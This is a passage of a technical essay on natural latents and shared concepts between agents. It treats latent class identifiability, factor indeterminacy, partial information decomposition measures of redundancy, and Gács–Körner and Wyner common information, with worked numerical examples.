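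I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

the distribution determines all the parameters up to the names of the classes. In the test, each item has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and therefore a rank of 2, so the sum is 6, exactly what two classes require. If both classes did equally well on the third item, its rank would be 1 and the condition would fail. That item would reveal nothing about the class, and the other two would be as ambiguous as before.

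Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, extend this to longer tests by sorting the items into three groups and treating each group as one variable. They show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 two-valued items are enough for r classes. That is three items for two classes, five for three or four, and 21 for a thousand. The result is generic, meaning it can fail only for a set of parameter values with zero volume. Statisticians had used such models for decades, for example to identify bacteria, while knowing that strict identifiability fails. The generic result explains why the models usually behave well.

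Counting parameters is not a reliable test of identifiability. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Leo Goodman with three classes and four two-valued items. The model has 14 parameters, fewer than the 15 dimensions of the space of possible distributions. But the distributions it can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, and infinitely many parameter settings give the same distribution. Goodman's test, based on the derivatives of the answer probabilities, detects such cases. According to *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (2021), however, it establishes only local identifiability, so quite different parameters might still fit equally well.

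These theorems also guarantee that if Alice and Bob both use two classes and there are at least three informative items, their latents follow the same rule P[Λ|X] up to the names of the classes, even though no single item reveals the class. Bob has to use the same number of classes as Alice, a restriction that Wentworth and Lorell don't impose. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a Bob who gives each of the eight possible answer patterns on a three-item test its own class. A natural latent needs only two observables and no limit on the number of classes, but far fewer distributions have one.

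Agreement about the rule also doesn't settle who belongs to which class. Suppose Alice and Bob have seen so many three-item tests that they know every parameter exactly. When someone gets two answers right and one wrong, they both calculate a 90% probability that the person knows the material, and further data about other people won't change it. Two-to-one splits in either direction occur on 27% of tests. If Alice and Bob each draw a value of Λ at random from the same rule, they will disagree on 18% of the people with these splits.

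### Factor indeterminacy

Factor analysts have argued about this gap between a model and its individual cases for almost a century. In a review of Spearman's 1927 book, Edwin Wilson pointed out that more than one variable could serve as g. This is true even when the loadings are known exactly.

Let F̂ be the best linear prediction of the factor from the test scores, and ρ the correlation between F̂ and F. Take any random variable S with mean 0 and variance 1 that is unrelated to the scores, such as a suitably scaled series of dice rolls. Both of the variables

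F′ = F̂ + √(1 − ρ²) S and F″ = F̂ − √(1 − ρ²) S

then fit the factor model perfectly. They have the same correlations with every score as the original factor, and they leave errors that are just as uncorrelated. In 1955 Louis Guttman proposed measuring the indeterminacy by the lowest possible correlation between two such factors, which is 2ρ² − 1.

Suppose every item has a loading of 0.5, so any two items have a correlation of 0.25. With n items, ρ² = n/(n + 3) and Guttman's minimum is (n − 3)/(n + 3). Three items are enough to determine the loadings, but the minimum correlation is then zero, so two factors that fit the data equally well can be uncorrelated. The minimum rises to 0.54 with ten items, 0.82 with thirty and 0.94 with a hundred.

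Psychometricians disagree about what this means. In *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, McDonald argues that a factor is uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate, and that Guttman's measure conflicts with the model's basis in probability theory. David Bartholomew likewise saw the indeterminacy as only ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity. Peeters replies that calculating the uncertainty doesn't remove it, and that the best prediction F̂ doesn't satisfy the model's assumptions.

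Under Wentworth and Lorell's definition of a latent, McDonald is right on the first point. If S is normally distributed, F′ and F″ have the same distribution given the scores, so they are two draws from one latent. Guttman's minimum is the correlation in the worst case, where Bob's random part is exactly the opposite of Alice's. If they draw independently, as Wentworth and Lorell assume, the correlation is ρ², or 0.5 with three items. At that correlation, Alice and Bob are still far from agreeing about individuals, whichever side is right about the definition.

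Adding items reduces the indeterminacy, but Peeters shows that it disappears only in the limit of infinitely many items, provided that each factor keeps a fixed share of the items and their loadings, weighted by precision, don't shrink towards zero. The proof still holds if some of the errors are correlated. Peeters concludes that the factor model suits data with very many variables but may not suit traditional behavioural surveys.

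McDonald and Steiger also disagree about whether anyone may appeal to that limit. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, holds that the items on a test are a sample from an infinite domain of possible items, and that this domain uniquely defines the attribute. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s*, objects that nobody has said how to define such a domain without circularity, and that an analyst has only the items in the current study. The circularity objection is strong when the domain is defined only as "all items that measure the same factor", because that definition assumes there is one factor to measure.

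Redundancy avoids the objection because it concerns only the observables that Alice and Bob already share. It is stricter than determinacy because parts of the test must reveal the latent, not just the whole test. On a ten-item version of the test of knowledge, the uncertainty about Λ is 0.003 bits given all ten answers, 0.005 given any nine, 0.043 given any five and 0.469 given one. Λ therefore comes close to satisfying weak redundancy over the ten items and strong redundancy over the test's two halves, but not strong redundancy over single items.

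Two long tests can give close estimates of a continuous factor that still differ in the later decimal places. With loadings of 0.5, the stochastic redundancy error between two equal halves of a test is 0.16 bits when each half has one item, and it rises towards half a bit as the test gets longer. To make the error small, Alice has to round the factor to a fixed precision and use enough items in each half to determine the rounded value.

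## Copied bits and an AND gate: measuring redundant information

On the test of knowledge, one answer gives 0.531 bits of information about whether the person knows the material. Two answers together give 0.742 bits, less than the 1.062 bits they would give if their information didn't overlap. So both answers must provide at least 0.320 bits of the same information. The overlap could be larger if the pair gives information that neither answer gives alone.

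Partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory that dates from 2010, is an attempt to measure such an overlap exactly. Its central quantity is called redundancy, as is Wentworth and Lorell's second condition, but the two are different.

### Sources, a target and a lattice

In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) consider a target T and several sources of information about it. In neuroscience, the target might be a stimulus and the sources the responses of different neurons. For two sources, Williams and Beer divide the information into a redundant part R, which each source provides on its own; unique parts U₁ and U₂, each provided by only one source; and a synergistic part S, which requires both. If the sources are two independent fair bits and T records whether they differ, neither bit alone gives any information about T, but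 together they determine it, so all the information is synergistic.

The parts have to add up to the ordinary mutual informations:

I(T;X₁) = R + U₁

I(T;X₂) = R + U₂

I(T;X₁,X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

These are three equations with four unknowns, so standard information theory doesn't determine the parts. A definition of R would determine the other three. If no part is negative, R is at least I(T;X₁) + I(T;X₂) − I(T;X₁,X₂) and at most the smaller of I(T;X₁) and I(T;X₂). For the two test answers, these bounds are 0.320 and 0.531 bits.

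Williams and Beer define R by looking at one outcome of the target at a time. The specific information that a source X gives about the outcome t is the average drop in surprise at t,

I(T = t; X) = Σₓ P[x|t] log₂(P[t|x]/P[t]).

For each outcome t, their measure, I_min, takes the smallest specific information that any source gives about t, then averages these values over the outcomes. The two test answers are equally informative about each outcome, so I_min is 0.531 bits, the most it could be, and the synergy is 0.211 bits.

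With three sources, the information in groups of sources can overlap too. X₁ alone might provide something that X₂ and X₃ provide only in combination, which Williams and Beer write as {1}{23}. They arrange all such collections in a redundancy lattice. One collection is below another if every group in the higher one contains some group in the lower one, so redundancy never decreases from a lower collection to a higher one. The part that belongs to a collection is its redundancy minus all the parts below it. Two sources give 4 collections but only 3 equations, three give 18 collections and 7 equations, and four give 166 collections and 15 equations.

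The same lattice orders the forms of redundancy for natural latents. With three observables, strong redundancy corresponds to the lowest collection, {1}{2}{3}, and weak redundancy corresponds to {12}{13}{23}. If every group in one collection determines a latent, so does every group in any higher collection.

### Two copied bits

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let the target be the pair (X₁, X₂). Each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4, and seeing either bit raises the probability of the true outcome to 1/2. Each source therefore gives one bit of specific information about every outcome, so I_min is 1 bit. The unique information from each source is then zero, and the synergy is 1 bit.

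Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, object that the sources give the same amount of information but not the same information, since one reveals the first component of the target and the other reveals the second. To exclude this result, they propose an identity axiom, which requires the redundancy to equal I(X₁;X₂) when the target is a copy of the two sources. For the copied bits, I(X₁;X₂) is zero.

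The problem is more obvious in the field of tulips and sunflowers. If the target is a plant's exact height and colour, I_min is 3.32 bits, which is all the information that height provides about the target. But height and colour have only 1 bit of mutual information, which is the species.

Not everyone accepts the axiom. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, point to a measure based on what two observers both know. If both bits are 0, an observer of either one knows that at least one of them is 0. This rules out one of the four outcomes and raises the probability of the true one from 1/4 to 1/3, so the measure gives a redundancy of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. On this view, independent sources can share information about a target, and saying so does not confuse the amount of information with its content.

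Two other measures give zero redundancy for the copied bits. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed one of them, and *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) restates it. This measure defines the unique information U₁ as the smallest value of I(T;X₁|X₂) over all joint distributions Q with the same P[T, X₁] and P[T, X₂] as the real one. The idea is that unique information should depend only on how each source relates to the target. A copied target determines both bits, so the real distribution is the only candidate, and U₁ is 1 bit.

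*Intersection Information Based on Common Randomness* (Griffith, Chong and colleagues, 2013) proposes the other measure. It takes the sources' largest redund, the variable whose entropy is the Gács–Körner common information, and defines redundancy as the information this variable gives about the target. Independent sources have only a constant redund, so their redundancy is always zero.

### An AND gate

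An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and the target T is the output, which has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If X₁ is 0, the output must be 0, and if X₁ is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So H(T|X₁) is 0.5 bits and I(T;X₁) is 0.311 bits.

By symmetry, the two inputs give the same specific information, 1 bit about an output of 1 and 0.082 bits about an output of 0. I_min is the weighted average, 0.311 bits.

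Bertschinger's measure can be calculated using a device whose two inputs always agree. Half the time, both inputs are 0 and the output is 0. The other half, both inputs are 1 and the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each input is related to the output exactly as in the AND gate, but either input now makes the other superfluous. The unique parts are therefore zero, and the redundancy is again 0.311 bits.

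Griffith's measure gives 0 bits because the inputs are independent. Each input then has 0.311 bits of unique information, and the synergy falls from 0.5 to 0.189 bits.

The table adds the test answers and the field of flowers. All values are in bits.

| Sources and target | I(X₁;X₂) | I_min | Bertschinger's measure | Largest redund's information about T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair bits; the pair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
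| Two fair bits; their AND | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0 |
| Two test answers; knowledge of the material | 0.320 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Height and colour; species | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Height and colour; both exactly | 1 | 3.32 | 1 | 1 |

Rauh and colleagues argue that the inputs of an AND gate share information about the output, because when both are 0, either one is enough to deduce that the output is 0. This kind of redundancy comes from how the target depends on the sources, not from a relation between them. Critics reply that Bertschinger's measure overestimates it by including correlation between the sources. The imaginary device above, whose inputs are perfectly correlated, illustrates their objection.

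Oddly, the measure can also fall when the target gains information. If the target includes the two inputs as well as the output, it carries the same information as the inputs alone, and the redundancy drops from 0.311 bits to zero. Griffith's measure was the first to avoid this.

### What no measure can do

Rauh and colleagues proved that, with three or more sources, the identity axiom is incompatible with Williams and Beer's axioms if no part may be negative. In their example, the sources are two independent fair bits and a third bit that records whether they differ, and the target is all three bits. Any two sources are independent and determine the third, so the target is a relabelled copy of that pair, and by the identity axiom the pair has no redundancy. Each source provides 1 bit about the target, so without overlap the three would provide 3 bits, but the target's entropy is only 2 bits.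 In the lattice, the part for {12}{13}{23} therefore has to be −1 bit or lower.

Matthias and colleagues show that this proof needs the identity axiom only for independent sources. It also needs the assumption, unstated in the original, that relabelling the target's outcomes changes nothing. Bertschinger's measure meets all these requirements for two sources, but the theorem implies that no extension to three or more sources can.

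Their main result applies even to two sources and doesn't use the identity axiom. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, so it is natural to want redundancy to obey one too, with the redundancy about (T₁, T₂) equal to the redundancy about T₁ plus the redundancy about T₂ given T₁. In the example of the two copied bits, we can also describe the target as X₁ together with D, which records whether the bits differ.

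If we start with X₁, the redundancy is zero because the second source carries no information about X₁. The second term is also zero because, once X₁ is given, the first source adds no information about D. If we start with D, the first term is zero because neither source alone carries information about D. But given D, each source determines X₁, so the second term is 1 bit. The total is 0 bits in one order and 1 bit in the other, the same two values that the identity axiom and I_min give for the copied bits.

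So no measure of redundant information can satisfy the chain rule, keep every part non-negative, and give the same result whatever order the target's components are listed in. The argument uses non-negativity only in extreme cases, where the redundancy is zero because one source carries no information about the target, or where all the information about the target is redundant because two sources each determine it.

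Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 measures and find no consensus on which is best. They check each one against about twenty proposed properties. Bertschinger's satisfies the most, with 16. Only three measures keep every part non-negative for three or more sources, and all three assign redundancy to the copied bits. The newest, by Lyu and colleagues, uses the idea of an intervention from causal inference, but it can give a source unique information even when the other source is identical.

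Some researchers accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation. Suppose the target records whether two fair bits differ, and both bits are 0. If one observer sees each bit, both observers know that at least one bit is 0, which leaves three equally likely combinations. The bits are equal in only one of these, so the shared knowledge lowers the probability of the true answer from 1/2 to 1/3. The measure based on shared knowledge therefore gives a redundancy of −0.585 bits. Artemy Kolchinsky instead gives up the requirement that the parts add up to the total, but Matthias and colleagues object that the result is no longer a decomposition of mutual information.

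### A quantity and a variable

A decomposition measures, in bits, the redundant information about a target. Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition has no target, and it identifies variables rather than an amount of information. This difference matters for translation because Alice needs to know which of her concepts Bob can recover, and she cannot learn that from a figure of 0.311 bits.

One can still connect the two by making the latent the target. The equations for two sources then give

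I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = U₂ + S,

which is the stochastic redundancy error. The split between U₂ and S depends on the measure, but the total doesn't. If the AND gate's output is the latent and its inputs are the observables, Bertschinger's measure gives 0 + 0.5 and Griffith's gives 0.311 + 0.189, so the error is 0.5 bits either way. The dispute over measures is about how to divide an overlap that is only partial, and a redund has no such remainder to divide.

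Harder's objection to I_min therefore doesn't apply to the condition, because f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) requires the two observables to yield the same value, not just the same amount of information. For the copied bits, only a constant satisfies this equation. The impossibility theorems don't apply either, since the condition doesn't require anything to add up to a total. The tradeoff is that the condition doesn't describe the many distributions that have no interesting natural latent.

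The condition also does not capture the redundancy that an AND gate creates. A constant is an exact natural latent over two independent inputs, whatever device they are connected to. This is reasonable for finding what the observables have in common, but someone who wants to know whether either of two sensors could predict a failure alone needs a measure that includes a target variable, here the failure.

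The exact condition shares the main weakness of Griffith's measure. In one example from Griffith and colleagues, one source determines the target completely and the other gives 0.99 bits about it. The redundancy should be 0.99 bits, but their measure gives zero because the sources never share an exact variable. The dwarf sunflower has the same effect on the species. Approximate natural latents avoid this problem, since the species still has errors of less than 0.01 bits after the dwarf appears.

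When the target is the pair of sources, Griffith's measure equals the entropy of the largest redund, and the identity axiom requires the measure to equal I(X₁;X₂). As the field of flowers example showed, these two quantities are equal exactly when the largest redund also mediates between the sources, which makes it a natural latent. So Griffith's measure satisfies the axiom if and only if the sources have an exact natural latent.

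### Maximising a sum of mutual informations

Daniel C, in an online post called *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, proposes a way to search for natural latents. Since H(Λ|Xᵢ) = H(Λ) − I(Xᵢ;Λ), the deterministic redundancy errors add up to

Σᵢ H(Λ|Xᵢ) = nH(Λ) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Λ).

At a fixed entropy, then, the latent with the largest sum of mutual informations has the smallest total redundancy error. The mediation error contains the same sum:

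Σᵢ H(Xᵢ|Λ) − H(X|Λ) = [Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X)] + I(X;Λ) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Λ).

The term in square brackets depends only on the data, and for two observables it is their mutual information. If Λ is a function of the observables, I(X;Λ) equals H(Λ). At a given entropy, each extra bit in the sum then lowers both the mediation error and the total redundancy error by one bit, so the two conditions don't conflict. The sum should also be easier to estimate than the mediation error, because each of its terms involves only one observable.

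The method works perfectly in the field of flowers. The sum cannot exceed nH(Λ), which is 2 bits here because n = 2 and the species has an entropy of 1 bit. The species reaches this limit, so all the errors are zero.

The inputs of the AND gate are a harder test. There are 15 different functions of two fair bits if we ignore how their outputs are labeled, but these have only five possible entropies. The table gives the best function at each entropy.

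| H(Λ) | Function with the largest sum | Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ) | Mediation error | Total redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.811 | AND | 0.623 | 0.189 | 1 |
| 1 | Copy of one bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | One bit, plus the other if the first is 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Both bits | 2 | 0 | 2 |

At 0.811 bits, the search returns the AND output or one of its three mirror images, even though the inputs share no information. The sums can only be used to rank latents of equal entropy, so the method depends on choosing the entropy well. A follow-up post, *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, varies entropy to trade one error against the other and states that the mediation error can only fall as entropy rises. But among these functions, the mediation error rises from 0 to 0.189 bits before it falls again.

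The table also shows a limitation of adding the redundancy errors. The AND output has an error of 0.5 bits for each input, while a copy of one bit has errors of 0 and 1 bits. The totals are equal, but the AND output is better when judged by the largest error.

The proof for the mediation error fails if the latent can contain noise of its own. Suppose Λ is the flip of a weighted coin, independent of the inputs, that lands heads a quarter of the time. It has the same entropy as the AND output, and its sum of mutual informations is zero, the lowest possible. But the inputs are still independent given the flip, so its mediation error is zero, while the AND output's is 0.189 bits. The claim that the largest sum minimises both errors therefore holds only for latents that are functions of the observables.

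The two conditions themselves narrow down the choice of entropy. If Λ is a natural latent over two observables and none of its three errors exceeds ε, then

I(X₁;X₂) − ε ≤ H(Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂) + 2ε.

This follows from expanding I(X₁;X₂,Λ) in two ways with the chain rule. For the AND gate's inputs, the search should therefore start at zero entropy, where it finds the constant. With n observables and strong redundancy, an exact natural latent has entropy [Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X)]/(n − 1), which can be computed from the data before the search begins.

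## A noisy copy: Gács–Körner and Wyner common information

Most pairs of observables have no exact natural latent, because even their largest redund leaves some of the dependence between them unexplained. In the 1970s, information theorists found two ways to measure how far such a pair is from having one, both as answers to communication problems.

A simple pair of this kind is a fair bit X₁ and a noisy copy X₂, which differs from X₁ with probability 0.18. The two answers on the test of knowledge have the same joint distribution as this pair. The mutual information is 1 − h(0.18) = 0.320 bits. All four combinations of values can occur, so the only redund is a constant.

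### What two observers can extract

Péter Gács and János Körner considered two observers, here Alice and Bob, who watch a long series of paired observations. Alice sees only the values of X₁ and Bob sees only the values of X₂. Without communicating, each computes a string from what they have seen. The two strings must match with a probability close to 1, and they should contain as many bits per observation as possible. In 1973 Gács and Körner proved that the best rate is

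C_GK = max H(f₁(X₁)), over functions with f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

This is the entropy of the largest redund, the group label from the field of flowers. The theorem shows that even if Alice and Bob process a million observations at once and allow occasional mismatches, in the long run they agree on no more bits per observation than if they read off the label for each observation separately.

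The rate is zero for the noisy copy. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) outlines a proof that uses the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation between any function of X₁ and any function of X₂. The only functions of a bit are constants and relabelled copies, so here the maximal correlation is the ordinary correlation, 0.64. Combining independent observations into blocks doesn't raise it. Therefore, if Alice and Bob each compute a fair bit from their own sequence, the two bits match at most 82% of the time, however long the sequences are. They can reach 82% by each reporting the first value they saw.

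### What it costs to explain the dependence

Aaron Wyner approached the question from the side of the mediators in 1975. He asked how little information about the observables a mediator can carry:

C_W = min I(X₁,X₂;Λ), over latents with I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.

The coding problem behind this definition uses a network Wyner devised with Robert Gray. A sender sees both sequences. One receiver needs the X₁ sequence and the other needs X₂. The sender has a private link to each receiver and a shared link that reaches both. Sending everything takes at least H(X₁,X₂) bits per pair in total, which is 1.680 bits for the noisy copy. The sender could put all of it on the shared link, but then each receiver would receive 1.680 bits to recover a single bit. Wyner's common information is the lowest rate on the shared link that keeps the total at its minimum.

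For a copy that differs from the original with probability p, Wyner found

C_W = 1 + h(p) − 2h(a), where a = ½(1 − √(1 − 2p)).

With p = 0.18, the square root is 0.8 and a is 0.1, so C_W = 1 + 0.680 − 0.938 = 0.742 bits. The mediator that achieves this is a hidden fair bit, and each observable independently matches it with probability 0.9. In the test, this bit is whether the person knows the material.

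A short argument shows that no mediator is cheaper. For any mediator,

I(X₁,X₂;Λ) = H(X₁,X₂) − H(X₁|Λ) − H(X₂|Λ),

so the best one leaves as much uncertainty as possible about each observable. For each value of Λ, let u be the probability that X₁ is 1 minus the probability that it is 0, and let v be the same difference for X₂. Because the observables are independent given Λ, the average of uv over the values of Λ is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Since (u² + v²)/2 is never less than uv, its average is at least 0.64. The entropy of a bit is a decreasing, concave function of the square of this difference, so on average it can't exceed the entropy at u² = 0.64. There u is 0.8, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.469 bits. The two conditional entropies therefore add up to at most 0.938 bits, which the hidden bit attains.

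In the network, the sender sends 0.742 bits per pair over the shared link and 0.469 over each private link. The total of 1.680 bits is the minimum.

Wyner's value also answers another problem, which is the common thread in Yu and Tan's monograph. Two machines that can't communicate receive the same random string, and each may also use randomness of its own. They have to produce sequences that look like X₁ and X₂. They could share the hidden bit, at 1 bit per pair, and each flip it with probability 0.1. For long sequences, Wyner's value of 0.742 bits per pair is enough, because the machines can draw the hidden sequence from a fixed list containing only a small fraction of all possible sequences and still produce very nearly the right distribution. If the distribution has to be exactly right, the noisy copy needs more than 0.742 bits per pair.

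### The squeeze

The network also gives a concrete meaning to the three errors of any latent. Suppose the sender encodes Λ on the shared link, at a rate of I(X₁,X₂;Λ), and uses the private links to send the remaining information about each variable, at rates H(X₁|Λ) and H(X₂|Λ). The total rate exceeds the minimum by I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the mediation error. The first receiver gets I(Λ;X₂|X₁) more bits than the H(X₁) it needs, and this surplus is a stochastic redundancy error. The second receiver's surplus is the other redundancy error. With the hidden bit, each receiver gets 1.211 bits to recover one, a surplus of 0.211 bits.

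Adding up what the two receivers take in counts the shared link twice. Subtracting the total sent leaves the rate on the shared link:

I(X₁,X₂;Λ) = I(X₁;X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) − I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, an online post from July 2026, derives this identity from the chain rule and calls it a sum rule. The identity holds for every latent and every distribution.

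For a redund, the sum rule reduces to the identity from the field of flowers, by which its entropy is at most the mutual information. If Λ is a mediator, the last term is zero, and Λ carries the mutual information plus the two redundancy errors. Therefore

C_GK ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ C_W.

For the noisy copy, the three values are 0, 0.320 and 0.742 bits.

By the same identity, the left side is an equality exactly when the largest redund is a natural latent, and the right side is an equality exactly when some mediator has no stochastic redundancy error. Such a mediator might contain noise, but its distribution depends on the observables only through the group label, as in the field of flowers. Because it is a mediator, it also determines the label. Its value therefore tells you no more about the observables than the label does, so the label mediates too and is an exact natural latent. Hence one side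 is an equality exactly when the other is.

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) reports an equivalent condition that Wyner credited to M. Kaplan. The condition is that X₁ can be rewritten as a pair (X₁′, V) and X₂ as a pair (X₂′, V), with X₁′ and X₂′ independent given V. In the field of flowers, V is the species, and X₁′ and X₂′ specify which of the five classes within that species the plant belongs to.

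*Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a June 2026 post in the same series as the sum rule, interprets the chain as a statement about natural latents. Every redund carries at most C_GK bits and every mediator carries at least C_W bits, so a latent can be both only if C_GK and C_W are equal. The mutual information of the noisy copy lies strictly between the two, so no redund or mediator carries exactly that many bits.

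When there is a gap, which mediator is smallest depends on how size is measured. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* measures the gap by the entropy of the latents instead of their information about the observables. The noisy copy's mediator with the least entropy is a lopsided latent that equals 1 with probability 0.39, in which case both observables are 1. Otherwise it equals 0, and each observable is 1 with probability 0.18. This latent has less entropy than the fair hidden bit (0.965 bits compared with 1) but carries more information about the observables (0.851 bits compared with 0.742). If the pair had a natural latent, that latent would be the smallest mediator by both measures.

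### More observables and harder calculations

Both definitions extend to n observables. Adding an observable never increases the Gács–Körner common information, which must be extractable from every observable, and never decreases the Wyner common information, which is the least information a mediator needs to make all the observables conditionally independent.

Karakasis and Saad illustrate this with an example by Wei Liu, Ge Xu and Biao Chen. A simplified version is enough here. Let U, V and T be independent fair bits, and let X₁ = (U, V), X₂ = (V, T) and X₃ = (T, U). Any two of the observables share one bit, which is an exact natural latent for that pair. Nothing is common to all three, so the Gács–Körner value for the triple is zero. The Wyner value is 3 bits, because a mediator has to account for every shared bit.

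The example also distinguishes weak from strong redundancy. The latent (U, V, T) is a mediator, and any two observables determine it, but no single one does. So the triple has an exact natural latent of 3 bits under weak redundancy but none under strong. The squeeze for n observables, whose lower end is the Gács–Körner value, applies to the strong form.

The Gács–Körner value is easy to compute, since the search for groups finds it for two observables and one can then add the others one at a time. Wyner's value is hard to compute. Finding a mediator means writing the joint probability table as a sum of tables, one for each value of the latent, with the observables independent in each. For two observables, the latent never needs more values than the joint table has cells, so the search is finite-dimensional. But the constraints multiply unknowns together, which rules out standard methods for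 convex problems. Wyner claimed an alternative formula for the minimum, which Yu and Tan disproved numerically.

One of the few other cases with a known answer is a copy that is never wrong but is missing with probability e. The mutual information is 1 − e bits. The Gács–Körner value is zero whenever e is positive, because both values of X₁ can occur with a missing copy. Wyner's value is 1 bit when e is at most 1/2 and h(e) bits when e is larger. If a tenth of the copies are missing, the mutual information is 0.9 bits and the best mediator carries 1 bit. If a tenth are flipped instead, the figures are 0.531 and 0.873 bits, a much wider gap.

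### Small amounts of noise

Any noise that connects two groups merges them, however rare it is, just as the dwarf sunflower does. If there were only two groups to begin with, the Gács–Körner value drops to zero. The table gives the three quantities, in bits, for a noisy copy at different noise levels.

| Probability that the copy differs | C_GK | I(X₁;X₂) | C_W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
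| 0.01 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.742 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approximate natural latents don't have this discontinuity. When the copy is wrong 1% of the time, X₁ is still a mediator, and X₂ determines it to within 0.081 bits.

But approximation repairs the problem only for agents who share a distribution. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024), Wentworth described what can go wrong when their distributions differ. A channel takes a string of a million random bits, X₁, and outputs another million-bit string, X₂. Alice is almost certain that X₂ is a copy of X₁, but she gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, that the channel is broken and X₂ is unrelated to X₁. Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

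The input string is an approximate natural latent for Alice, and a constant is one for Bob, with all errors below a billionth of a bit. The KL divergence between the agents' distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small for a system of this size. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits of information about the observables, while Bob's contains none. With a longer channel and smaller probabilities, this difference can grow exponentially relative to the divergence.

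The translation theorem can therefore fail when the agents' predictions differ slightly, as Wentworth and Lorell still acknowledged in the discussion of their 2025 paper. They added that a version based on Solomonoff induction, which weights hypotheses by the length of the programs that express them, avoids this problem.

Commenters questioned whether it is a problem. One pointed out that a short paper with a decisive experiment can overturn a scientific theory, so a few bits of evidence should be able to change an agent's concepts. Another doubted that agents trained on slightly different data would differ as Alice and Bob do, and suggested that a realistic agent would keep "the channel works" and "the channel is broken" as separate hypotheses, each with its own latent. Alice and Bob would then have the same concepts and disagree only about which of them applies.

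A simple calculation supports this last suggestion. Let Λ be the string if the input and output match, and "no signal" if they don't. For both Alice and Bob, this latent is natural to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits, which is better than the latents they started with. Even for someone who considers both hypotheses equally likely, its redundancy error is only 1 bit, out of half a million bits of mutual information. The example proves that near-agreement doesn't guarantee a translation between the latents two agents already have, but it doesn't prove that they lack a concept they could share.

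A theorem in *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (August 2024) supports a similar conclusion. If a latent stays approximately natural when the weights in a mixture of distributions change, it is approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. Alice could therefore test a latent by varying her confidence in each hypothesis. Her original latent, the input string, fails this test because its redundancy error is a million bits if the channel is broken.

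Wentworth's post considers replacing the KL divergence with another measure of closeness, but gives more detail on a different remedy, in which each agent builds a latent by resampling every observable given the others. In the example, the two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but Alice and Bob agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what any given value of the latent implies about the observables. An addition to the post proves a general bound on this disagreement. The bound is proportional to the divergence between the agents' distributions and also grows with the number of observables, and Wentworth calls it mediocre.

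### Trading one error for the other

Researchers have relaxed both common informations to allow for small errors. For Gács–Körner, Salamatian and colleagues look for the highest-entropy function of X₁ that X₂ determines to within δ bits. This changes little for the noisy copy, because the only non-constant function of X₁ is X₁ itself, up to relabeling. The maximum entropy is therefore 0 until δ reaches 0.680 bits, where it jumps to 1 bit. Noise in the latent doesn't help either, since Rudolf Ahlswede and Körner showed that a latent without stochastic redundancy errors can't carry more than C_GK bits about the observables.

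The relaxed version of Wyner's quantity is more useful. Michael Gastpar and Erixhen Sula define C_W(δ) as the least information about the observables that a latent can carry if its mediation error is at most δ. By the sum rule, a latent with a mediation error of exactly δ has stochastic redundancy errors that add up to at least

C_W(δ) − I(X₁;X₂) + δ.

At δ = 0, this equals Wyner's common information minus the mutual information, which is 0.422 bits for the noisy copy. Every exact mediator therefore has a redundancy error of at least 0.211 bits for at least one observable. The hidden bit's error is exactly 0.211 bits for both, so no exact mediator is closer to being natural by this measure.

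*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* works out the whole tradeoff for two normally distributed observables with correlation ρ, using a formula for C_W(δ) that Sula and Gastpar had found. Their maximal correlation is also ρ, so C_GK is zero unless they are perfectly correlated. The smallest redundancy error that a latent can have for both observables at once is

½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)), where r = √(1 − 2⁻²ᵟ).

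Here r is the correlation that the latent leaves unexplained. If ρ is 0.8, the mutual information is 0.737 bits and Wyner's common information is 1.585 bits, more than twice as much. The table gives some points on the curve.

| Mediation error | Smallest redundancy error for each observable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.424 |
| 0.05 | 0.258 |
| 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.737 | 0 |

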